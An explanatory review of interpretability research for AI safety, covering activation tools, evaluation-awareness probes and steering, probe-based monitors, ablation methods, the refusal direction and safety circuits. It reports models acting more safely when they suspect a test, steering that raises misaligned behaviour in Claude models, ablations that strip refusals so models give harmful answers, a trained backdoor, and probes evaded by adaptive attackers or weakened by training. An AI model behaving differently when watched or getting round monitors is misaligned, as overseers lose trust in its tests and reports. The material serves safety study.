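| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
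|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model or when the target wrote out its reasoning. Allowing Opus 4.8 more tool calls made no detectable difference.

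The tools did change the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 effective edits that the researchers examined.

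A correlation in the activations can mislead. In one example, a user asked Gemma what goals people set on a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, but it is also the name of a famous streamer. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour, but the predictor had concluded that the default was irrelevant because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers.

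The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular quirk. Such training can leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes the concept easy to spot. In CHIVE, however, the cause was an ordinary feature of the prompt.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tools might still help researchers scan many transcripts for something odd.

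In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens, and a full investigation costs only a dollar or two. Developers use activations when no such check is available, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Most of the behaviours in the study were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal patterns.

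System cards often describe what a model believed, for instance that bypassing a permission check was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief, which is a causal claim. The post concludes that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence." It also notes that most case studies in system cards don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the activations added.

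### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 and other open models

A model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau examined whether a probe can detect this evaluation awareness, whether models verbalise it, and whether steering along the probe's direction changes what the models write (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). They studied six open models, and also compared versions of two sizes of OLMo 3 from four stages of training.

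The probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. Subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other gave a direction at each layer. At each model's best layer, this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Differences in topic, style and length between the conversations and the benchmark questions could account for some of the separation, though the matched pairs make this less likely.

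The models' responses rarely mentioned a test. A judge model scored 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3, and gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The rank correlation between the probe's and the judge's scores stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer.

This figure is low partly because verbalisation was so rare. If 5% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, even a probe that ranked every 1 above every 0 would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation was weaker than the strongest from random directions.

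The measured amount of verbalised awareness also depends on the judge's instructions. With looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, the judge scored 57% to 67% of responses above 0 for the OLMo 3 versions trained beyond the initial stage. Under the strict instructions, the share was about 3% to 6%. The researchers read 80 responses from OLMo 3 and another model family that the strict judge had scored 0 and the loose judge had scored at least 75. Only four mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the instructions or the role assigned in the prompt, so the stricter count is probably closer to the truth.

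The probe was a weak predictor of which responses would mention a test, but steering along its direction made such mentions more common. The judge's average score rose by up to about 0.7 points in the smaller OLMo 3 model and 0.2 in the larger one.

The measures also changed differently during training. The direction already separated tests from conversations in the base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, and the direction hardly changed in later training. In the larger model, the share of responses with a score above 0 rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. The effect of steering grew through training in the smaller model, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base version.

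A model that rarely says it is being tested may still distinguish tests from ordinary use. Even if a probe accurately detects this distinction in its activations, that does not show that the distinction affected the test results.

### A proposed check for safety probes

An online forum post proposes that anyone relying on a safety probe test its direction in three ways. Let h be the activations at one token and v the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.

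- **Detect:** use h·v to classify new examples.
- **Steer:** replace h with h − αv, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer as α grows.
- **Remove:** replace h with h − (h·v)v, which leaves no component along v, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

According to the post, researchers usually stop after steering. Steering strongly enough along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Removing the direction, a form of ablation, is meant to test whether the model normally relies on it.

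The post reports tests of this on four families of models, with probes for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering worked throughout, but removal often failed. For Gemma-2, removing the original refusal direction increased refusals by 3 percentage points. The post attributes this to confounders such as formality or sentence length, which may differ between prompts a model refuses and prompts it accepts. After a correction for the main pattern of variation within each group, removing the new direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points.

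The proposed procedure calculates the direction with and without this correction. It keeps the uncorrected version if the two are closely aligned and otherwise uses the corrected one. It then removes the chosen direction and raises an alarm unless the behaviour clearly becomes rarer. In 22 test cases, the procedure recovered all 17 directions that the post counts as causal and raised an alarm in the other five.

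Several limitations weaken this record. The author set the cut-off for "closely aligned" using the same 22 cases, although a wide range of values would have led to the same choices. The author also treats removing a direction as the proof that it is causal, but removal is the last step of the procedure itself, so no independent standard confirms the 17 successes. The source is a forum post about two behaviours, and the author presents the cut-off as a proof of concept.

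*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test necessity. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, removed a probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Removing the information a probe reads may not remove it from the model, because activations may hold the same information more than once. For example, they might contain a fact y twice, as (y, y), with the probe reading the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The model's behaviour will change if it was using the first copy and stay the same if it was using the second, but the activations still contain the fact either way.

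Jiang therefore kept removing directions until a new probe did no better than chance, or until 100 were gone. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

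Jiang's models are much simpler than chatbots, but the same problem could affect safety probes. An alarm from the forum post's procedure may mean only that the model was using another copy of the information. A removal that changes behavior is easier to interpret. If refusals become rarer when researchers remove the probe's direction, but not when they remove a random one, refusals depend at least partly on the probe's direction, even if the same information remains elsewhere in the model.

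### When a correlation is enough

A monitor built on a probe can make a system safer even if the model never uses the information that the probe reads. The monitor works by flagging or blocking harmful requests, so its scores only have to correlate with harmfulness on the inputs it will receive.

Probes suit this job because they require little extra computation. The language model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself has to be run. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes matched a separate language model used as a monitor, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to the monitoring model gave fewer errors than either method alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

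The correlation can fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One possible cause is averaging scores over tokens. If 50 tokens in a harmful passage score 4 each and every other token scores −1, a prompt of 100 tokens averages 1.5, but a document of 10,000 tokens averages about −0.98. A monitor with a threshold of 0 would flag the prompt but miss the document. Using the highest token scores instead of the average improved results on long inputs. The new probe designs still had some trouble with multi-turn conversations and did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

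Retraining the model can also make a probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning, but new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of it. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most damage to the probes that detect private data.

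A probe's threshold may be wrong after a model update, even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. If the update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC does not change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), safety fine-tuning shifted detection and false-alarm rates more than a matched amount of general fine-tuning did. Developers may therefore need to recalibrate a probe after safety fine-tuning.

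The risk is greater if the developer trains the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It proposes continuing to update the probe as the model changes. The developer also needs to measure the behaviour directly, because a lower score could mean that the model has improved or that the probe no longer detects the problem.

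## Removing parts inside a model

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies safe behaviour, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses it. The usual intervention is ablation, which removes a component or replaces it with an uninformative substitute. If harmful answers then become more common, the component seems to have been preventing some of them. That conclusion depends heavily on the substitute researchers choose and what they compare the result with.

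### Choosing a replacement

In an internal ablation, the researcher chooses a part of the model, such as a layer, a direction in the activations, or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one token to another). They then choose a value to replace the part's normal output, rerun the model on a set of prompts, and compare the results with those of the intact model.

Removing a part always means replacing its output with other values, because later layers need numbers as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements and proposes a new one, the optimised constant.

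These choices can give very different results. Suppose one part of a customer-service assistant has the value 8 on requests for another customer's address and 0 on ordinary requests. The assistant declines a request whenever the value is above 5. A researcher tests it on 60 address requests and 40 ordinary ones. Let A(x) be the part's normal value on input x, and let a be the value that replaces it.

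| Replacement | Formula | Value here | Address requests still declined | Decisions changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 | 60 |
| Mean | a = E[A(X)] | 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 60 |
| Value from a random input (resampling) | a = A(X′) | 8 or 0 | 36 of 60 on average | 48 on average |
| Value from a neutral version of the input | a = A(π(x)) | 0 | 0 of 60 | 60 |
| Optimised constant | a* = argmin E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] | Anything above 5 | 60 of 60 | 40 |

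X is a random prompt from the test set, X′ is another drawn independently, and π(x) is a neutral version of x, such as a request for the customer's own address. M(X) is the intact model's response, and M_A(X, a) is its response with the part set to a. L measures how much two responses differ. Here it is 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise. The optimised constant is the value of a with the smallest average L.

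All five rows remove the same part, yet the share of address requests that the assistant still declines ranges from none to all. With the optimised constant it declines every request, so a researcher who tested only address requests would conclude that the part does nothing. A mean calculated from address requests alone causes the same problem, because it is 8. Both the test set and the prompts used to calculate the replacement should therefore include requests that the model would normally answer.

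Li and Janson explain the disagreement by separating two effects of replacing a part's value. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried about the input, and spoofing is the introduction of misleading information in its place. A value of 0 makes an address request look like an ordinary one to the later layers. The mean, 4.8, never occurs in normal use, so the later layers may respond to it in ways that training did not shape.

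The optimised constant a* keeps spoofing as low as possible. Let g(a) be the average loss when a constant a replaces the part, so that a* minimises g. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is an average of g over the possible values, which can't be lower than g(a*). So a* does the least damage of any replacement that carries no information about the input, and Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

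They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median part, replacing its output with the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. So on this task, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from giving the later layers misleading inputs. One weakness of the optimised constant is that it can supply a useful default, as it does for the 60 address requests in the example.

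### Restoring a part and removing it

Activation patching replaces a part's value in one run with its value from another. Suppose an assistant declines one request and answers a nearly identical one. To test removal, a researcher runs the declined request with the part's value from the answered one and checks whether the assistant still declines. To test restoration, they run the answered request with the part's value from the declined one and check whether the assistant now declines.

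These tests can produce opposite results for the same part. For example, two parts might differ between the runs, and the researcher might patch only one of them.

| How the two parts cause declining | Remove one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Still declines | Declines |
| Both are needed | Answers | Still answers |

Removing a part from a run in which the model declined a request tests whether the part is necessary for declining. Restoring it in a run in which the model answered tests whether it is sufficient to make the model decline. Removal alone will miss parts that have a backup, and restoration alone will miss parts that work only in combination with others.

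### The refusal direction

The best-known ablation result about safety concerns the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose strength correlates with, and partly causes, a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the models on 100 harmful instructions with and without the direction removed, and on 100 harmless ones with and without more of it added.

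The intact models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. When the direction was removed, they refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

The study used two outcome measures, which strengthens the result. One counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other used a separate model to judge whether the answer was unsafe. A damaged model that writes nonsense would stop using the stock phrases without starting to give unsafe answers.

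For each model, the researchers chose one direction from many candidates by how well it controlled refusal on one set of prompts, then tested it on other prompts. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection. The experiment shows that each model has a direction with this effect, but other directions could have it too.

The size of the effect also depended on the developer's default instruction. On another benchmark, with the direction removed, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when that instruction was absent and 22.6% when it was present. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 74.8% without the instruction and 79.2% with it. A direction can therefore be necessary for most refusals in one set-up and for far fewer in another.

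Later studies found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in the models they tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

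When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals from three models, those refusals almost disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal had a broader effect, reversing between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a component but also to depend on other components.

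Joad and colleagues point out that part of the fall in safety refusals comes from their choice of prompts. They drew the prompts from requests that the intact model had refused, so even a random disturbance would reverse some refusals.

Recognising harm and refusing to help may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier work that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model's activations could still mark a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal. Removing the refusal direction may therefore disable only the step that turns recognition into refusal.

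### Safety circuits

Other researchers look for whole circuits of cooperating parts. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find the attention heads and neurons responsible for safe behaviour in two open models. A neuron here is a unit that computes a single number. To test a circuit, they set the outputs of its parts to zero and measured how often the model gave harmful answers.

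In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the removed set contained 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons.

| Measure | Intact model | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, on requests like those used in the search | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmful answers, on a separate test for agents | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Correct answers, on a general knowledge test | 69.7% | 64.2% |

The effect on the separate test suggests that the search did not just fit its own examples. The model lost a modest amount of general ability, though more than the reported figure implies. Yu and colleagues report that it kept 92.1%, which matches the ratio of the two knowledge scores. But guessing on this four-option test would earn 25%, and the model kept about 88% of its score above that level.

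They also tested the opposite condition, keeping a small circuit and removing almost everything else. The share of harmful answers was 0% on both tests, and they concluded that the circuit is sufficient for safe behaviour. This evidence is weaker because a model that has lost about 99% of its heads and neurons might score 0% by writing nonsense, even though the search aimed for a circuit that declines harmful requests. Counting how often the model declined harmful requests and answered harmless ones would distinguish refusal from nonsense.

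Yu and colleagues, for example, trained a backdoor into a model (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) and then searched for the parts responsible. When they left a key technique out of the search, removing just 0.10% of the neurons eliminated the backdoor behaviour. But it also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to 0%, and they attributed the apparent success to the model's collapse.

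The circuit kept in one test had 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, which is fewer heads and more neurons than the circuit removed in the other. The two tests therefore can't together show that one circuit is both necessary and sufficient. A search restricted to neurons also found that removing a particular 0.32% of them, with every head left in place, raised harmful answers to 96.1%. Removing any of several different sets can evidently have almost the same effect, so calling one of them *the* safety circuit needs further argument.

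These results come from comparing the altered model with the intact one. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons would show how much of the change comes from losing that many parts. Random damage seems unlikely to produce coherent harmful answers to 96.9% of requests, but it could explain some of the lost knowledge.

### Compensation by other parts

Removing a part may have little effect because other parts compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and recorded the score of the model's top-ranked word.

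McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the word's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer did less damage than the direct effect implied. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, because removal also deprives later layers of information.

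To find out why, they replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output substantially increased layer 20's contribution. Layers that normally lower the word's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random and could have encouraged this kind of compensation.

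A layer's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect when later layers compensate for its removal. Suppose a layer adds 4 points to a word's score. Removing it causes one later layer to add 3 points instead of 1, and another to subtract 1 point instead of 2. The score falls by 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the total effect is a quarter of the direct effect.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven families of open models. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer therefore also removes the next layer's correction to it, so the measured effect combines both losses.

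Safety components may have backups of this kind. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. If removing a suspected safety component changes nothing, the model may still use it in normal operation. Researchers can check by removing the suspected backups at the same time, or by holding later layers at their normal values to measure the component's direct effect.

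The appropriate measure depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a model would stay safe after losing a part needs the total effect, which includes compensation. Someone who wants to explain how the intact model declines a request needs the direct effect as well.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can also change behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has three internal units. The first copies the input x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, though it does connect to the output. The third copies x and carries it to the output. A version with suitable weights is

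h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the output always equals x. In normal use, the third unit does all the work.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in information from a run where the input is 3. They patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. In those two units, the runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along v is (1, 1). The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network gives the same output for an input of 3, so the researcher may conclude that it stores its input along v.

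That conclusion is wrong, because neither of the first two units affects how the output varies in normal use. Patching both units completely would change them from (1, 0) to (3, 0) and leave the output at 1. The patch along v works because it turns a difference in the disconnected unit into a value for the dormant one.

Simple removal can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along v changes the units from (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input, although the network does not normally use v. A direction that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour could therefore pass the removal test for safety probes in the previous section.

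To check for this, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching along the remaining part. If the effect disappears, as it does in the tiny network, the original patch was probably misleading. They also suggest measuring how much activations normally vary along the remaining part, since activations barely vary along a dormant pathway.

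The problem occurs in real language models too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits results that Makelov and colleagues obtained on the task with Mary and John. Patching a single misleading direction within one block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. A larger effect from a direction than from its whole block is a useful warning sign but not conclusive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at its location. Checking the size of the edit is not enough either, since an edit no larger than the natural difference between two runs can activate a dormant pathway.

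Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the goal is to control a model, because the patch changes the output. But this change does not show that the model normally produces its behaviour through this pathway.

### Locating a part and editing it

Researchers often locate a part in order to change it. If patching shows that one layer matters for a fact or a refusal, they might edit the weights in that layer. Hase and colleagues tested this approach on facts in language models, using causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layer where a model appears to hold a fact. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), they found that the location of the fact did not predict which layer was best to edit.

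Tracing shows where information passes through the trained model on particular inputs, while editing depends on how changes to the weights affect the outputs. Similarly, cutting a lamp's cable turns off the light, but the cable is a poor place to change the light's colour. A developer therefore can't infer from a successful ablation where further safety training would work best.

The developer has to test the edit itself. Yu and colleagues kept their safety circuit out of a later round of training for helpfulness. On a test of harmful requests, the share of harmless responses fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%, compared with 89.3% after a standard training method. The two methods may also differ in other ways. Protecting an equally large random set of parts would show whether protecting this particular circuit made the difference.

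### Comparison ablations of the same size

An ablation that changes behaviour may still reveal little about what the removed part was computing, because any change of that size at that point in the model might do as much damage. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention blocks. These models have no safety training, but researchers use the same kind of ablation on language models.

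For each block, Kousar and Zia replaced the output x with its mean x̄ over 256 reference images. This adds a change Δ = x̄ − x to the activations. As a comparison intervention, they added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same point, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They repeated this with ten random shuffles per block, which gave a null distribution, the range of damage to expect from a change of that size alone. The part of the damage that depends on what the block computed is then

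C = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real ablation.

Every condition used the same 50,000 images. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for the smallest model, which has six blocks of each kind. In the group comparisons, blocks at the same stage of the model used the same shuffle, so their changes still lined up.

| Removed | Real ablation | Shuffled comparison | C |
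|---|---|---|---|
| The most damaging single block | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| The last attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 | +2.10 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 | +12.77 |

The block in the top row would rank as the most important in an ordinary ablation study because its location is sensitive and ablating it makes an unusually large change. Shuffled changes there did at least as much damage. After correcting for testing all 12 blocks, only ablating the last attention block did significantly more damage than the shuffled changes. Averaged over the blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016.

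The effects of removing whole groups held up against shuffled comparisons. Removing all six attention blocks did about seven times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and the shuffled comparison accounted for well under half of that damage. The blocks evidently carry information that the model needs, but most of this is not visible when they are removed one at a time. The results for pairs of neighbouring blocks were less clear. For the four pairs with the strongest joint effects, matched shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage, and removing the pair did significantly more damage than the shuffle in only one case.

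To check that the test could detect a difference, Kousar and Zia applied it to two classifiers with only attention blocks. It found significant differences in seven of 12 layers in one and eight of 12 blocks in the other. In some of these, the shuffled change did more damage than the real ablation. One reason is that shuffling can put large numbers where the model normally has small ones. A second comparison, which kept every number in place but randomly reversed signs, gave similar results in MambaVision.

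The values of C are also small partly because removing any single block does little damage. Relative to the total damage, the contribution of content was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, compared with 0.24 in one of the two attention-only classifiers and 0.91 in the other. A score of 0 means that shuffled changes reproduce all the damage. The finding is therefore specific to a model that tolerates the loss of single blocks unusually well.

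The measured effects also depended on the number of shuffles. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks appeared to have a content effect of 0.12 to 0.14 points when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle. With ten shuffles, the effects shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 points, and none was significant.

Varying the replacement value would not have revealed the problem. *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of an online set of validity criteria for interpretability, recommends comparing mean, zero and resampled replacements, and treats similar damage from all three as ruling out one source of collateral disruption. In MambaVision, however, mean and resampled replacements ranked the 12 blocks almost identically (rank correlation 0.96). Both disturb the same sensitive locations, so they can give similar results even when the block's content hardly matters.

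A size-matched comparison controls for the size and location of a change but not its direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction of the real change, the comparison attributes the effect of that sensitivity to content. It also would not reveal a dormant pathway, because a random change of equal size would probably leave the pathway largely inactive.

### Wording the result

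A well-controlled ablation supports a claim about how much a specific replacement changed a specific measure on specific inputs. In MambaVision, replacing the last attention block's output with its mean over 256 images lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.23 points, 0.19 points more than shuffled changes of the same size did. In SafeSeek, setting the chosen heads and neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests like those used in the search.

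The claim that "these parts make the model safe" is stronger than reporting the effect of removing them. It implies that the effect would persist with other replacements and other requests, that an equally large disturbance elsewhere would not produce it, and that the intact model normally declines requests through these parts. Researchers can test all but the last by changing the replacement, the prompts and the parts they remove. The last also requires the checks for dormant pathways and a measurement of the parts' direct effect in the intact model.

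## Steering a suspected cause: experiments on evaluation awareness

Models that mention being tested also tend to behave more safely. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) gave 440 potentially unsafe requests, three times each, to QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model refused in 93.5% of the 108 runs where its reasoning mentioned a test, and in about 57% of the other runs.

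Evaluation awareness might cause the extra refusals. If it does, test scores overstate how safely the model treats ordinary users, and a developer who credits those scores to safety training is partly wrong. But the gap of about 37 points is only an association. A crudely worded harmful request looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse, so the wording could be a confounder. The causation could also be reversed, with a model that was already going to refuse mentioning a test as one more reason.

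To test whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior, researchers need to change that awareness while keeping the request the same. Telling the model that it is talking to a real user is not enough. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) put such a statement in the developer's instructions in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, but models still classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as evaluations.

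Researchers can also edit the written reasoning. The forum post *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes adding remarks about being tested to the reasoning of eight open models, or deleting such remarks and letting the models continue. The models' answers changed little. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that concluded the opposite, that such remarks inflate measured safety. The disagreement may come from the choice of models and tests. Editing the text leaves any unspoken awareness in place, which is why researchers have turned to steering.

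### Building and applying the vector

Earlier work had shown that steering was feasible. Nguyen and colleagues found in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from real ones. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models towards or away from test awareness in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. This changed the models' safety behaviour, but the effect differed from model to model.

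Feng and colleagues describe a typical procedure, which they used for comparison with their own method:

1. They calculated a direction at each layer from 16 pairs of short texts, much as Heidari and colleagues did for their probe. One pair was "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The vector is v = (1/16) Σ (eᵢ − dᵢ), where eᵢ and dᵢ are the activations at the last token of the evaluator text and the real-user text in pair i.
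2. They chose six layers, mostly by how well the vector separated test texts from others, and then a strength. Strengths of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 left the model's writing coherent, but 2.4 did not.
3. They ran the safety tests while adding −0.6v to the activations at every token, which pushes the model away from "evaluator" and towards "real user".

On AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks for agents, this lowered the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%. The drop is weaker evidence that awareness had been causing refusals than it appears, because the share of runs that mentioned a test fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Even if each lost mention had turned a refusal into compliance, that would account for only 3 points of the 7.9-point drop in refusals.

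The remaining points have two possible explanations. Steering may have made the model refuse less by weakening awareness that it never put into words. That would be mediation, in which one thing affects another through a specified intermediate step. Or the vector may have affected refusal directly, because the difference between "real user" and "AI evaluator" also contains something else that influences whether the model refuses. Both would produce the same fall in refusals, but only the first would mean that awareness causes safe behaviour.

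It is also difficult to choose the steering strength. Steering too weakly may leave the evaluation awareness in place, and steering too strongly damages the model. In the experiments in the post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the range of usable strengths was narrower for larger models.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic applied steering to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, this model mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Hua, a researcher who was running similar experiments, summarised Anthropic's method in a forum post. Some steering vectors came from contrasting texts that presented a scenario as real or as fiction. Others came from labelled sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic steered against features related to evaluation that had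 become more active during the later stages of training.

Steering made the model mention tests less often, and sometimes made it misbehave more. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, highlights a feature for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing that feature sharply reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends). He thinks this is the result to expect if the feature had been supporting the good behaviour.

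Judging by its label, the feature may also help the model recognise fake or suspicious content in ordinary use, as it needs to when a message pretends to come from the user's bank. Suppressing the feature might make the model less cautious in general, including about a dubious plan of its own. Misbehaviour would then increase even if the model had never treated tests differently from real work.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. The vectors again reduced mentions of testing, but Hua reports that they had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that, like its own tests, offered an opportunity to misbehave, but it left such prompts out of Opus 4.5's training. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. That explanation fits the results, but the two models also differ in other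 ways.

The small effect could also mean that steering failed to remove the awareness. Hua notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer, and he would have liked the steering to eliminate mentions of testing. A reply to his post objects that zero mentions would prove little, because the vector might only make the model less willing to say controversial things, while unspoken awareness continued to influence it. Anthropic also steered the model in tests where it had not mentioned testing, which partly addresses this concern.

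In 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing a vector called "Testing vs. Conversation" reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Ivanov. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Other awareness vectors and random vectors, tested for comparison, had much smaller effects.

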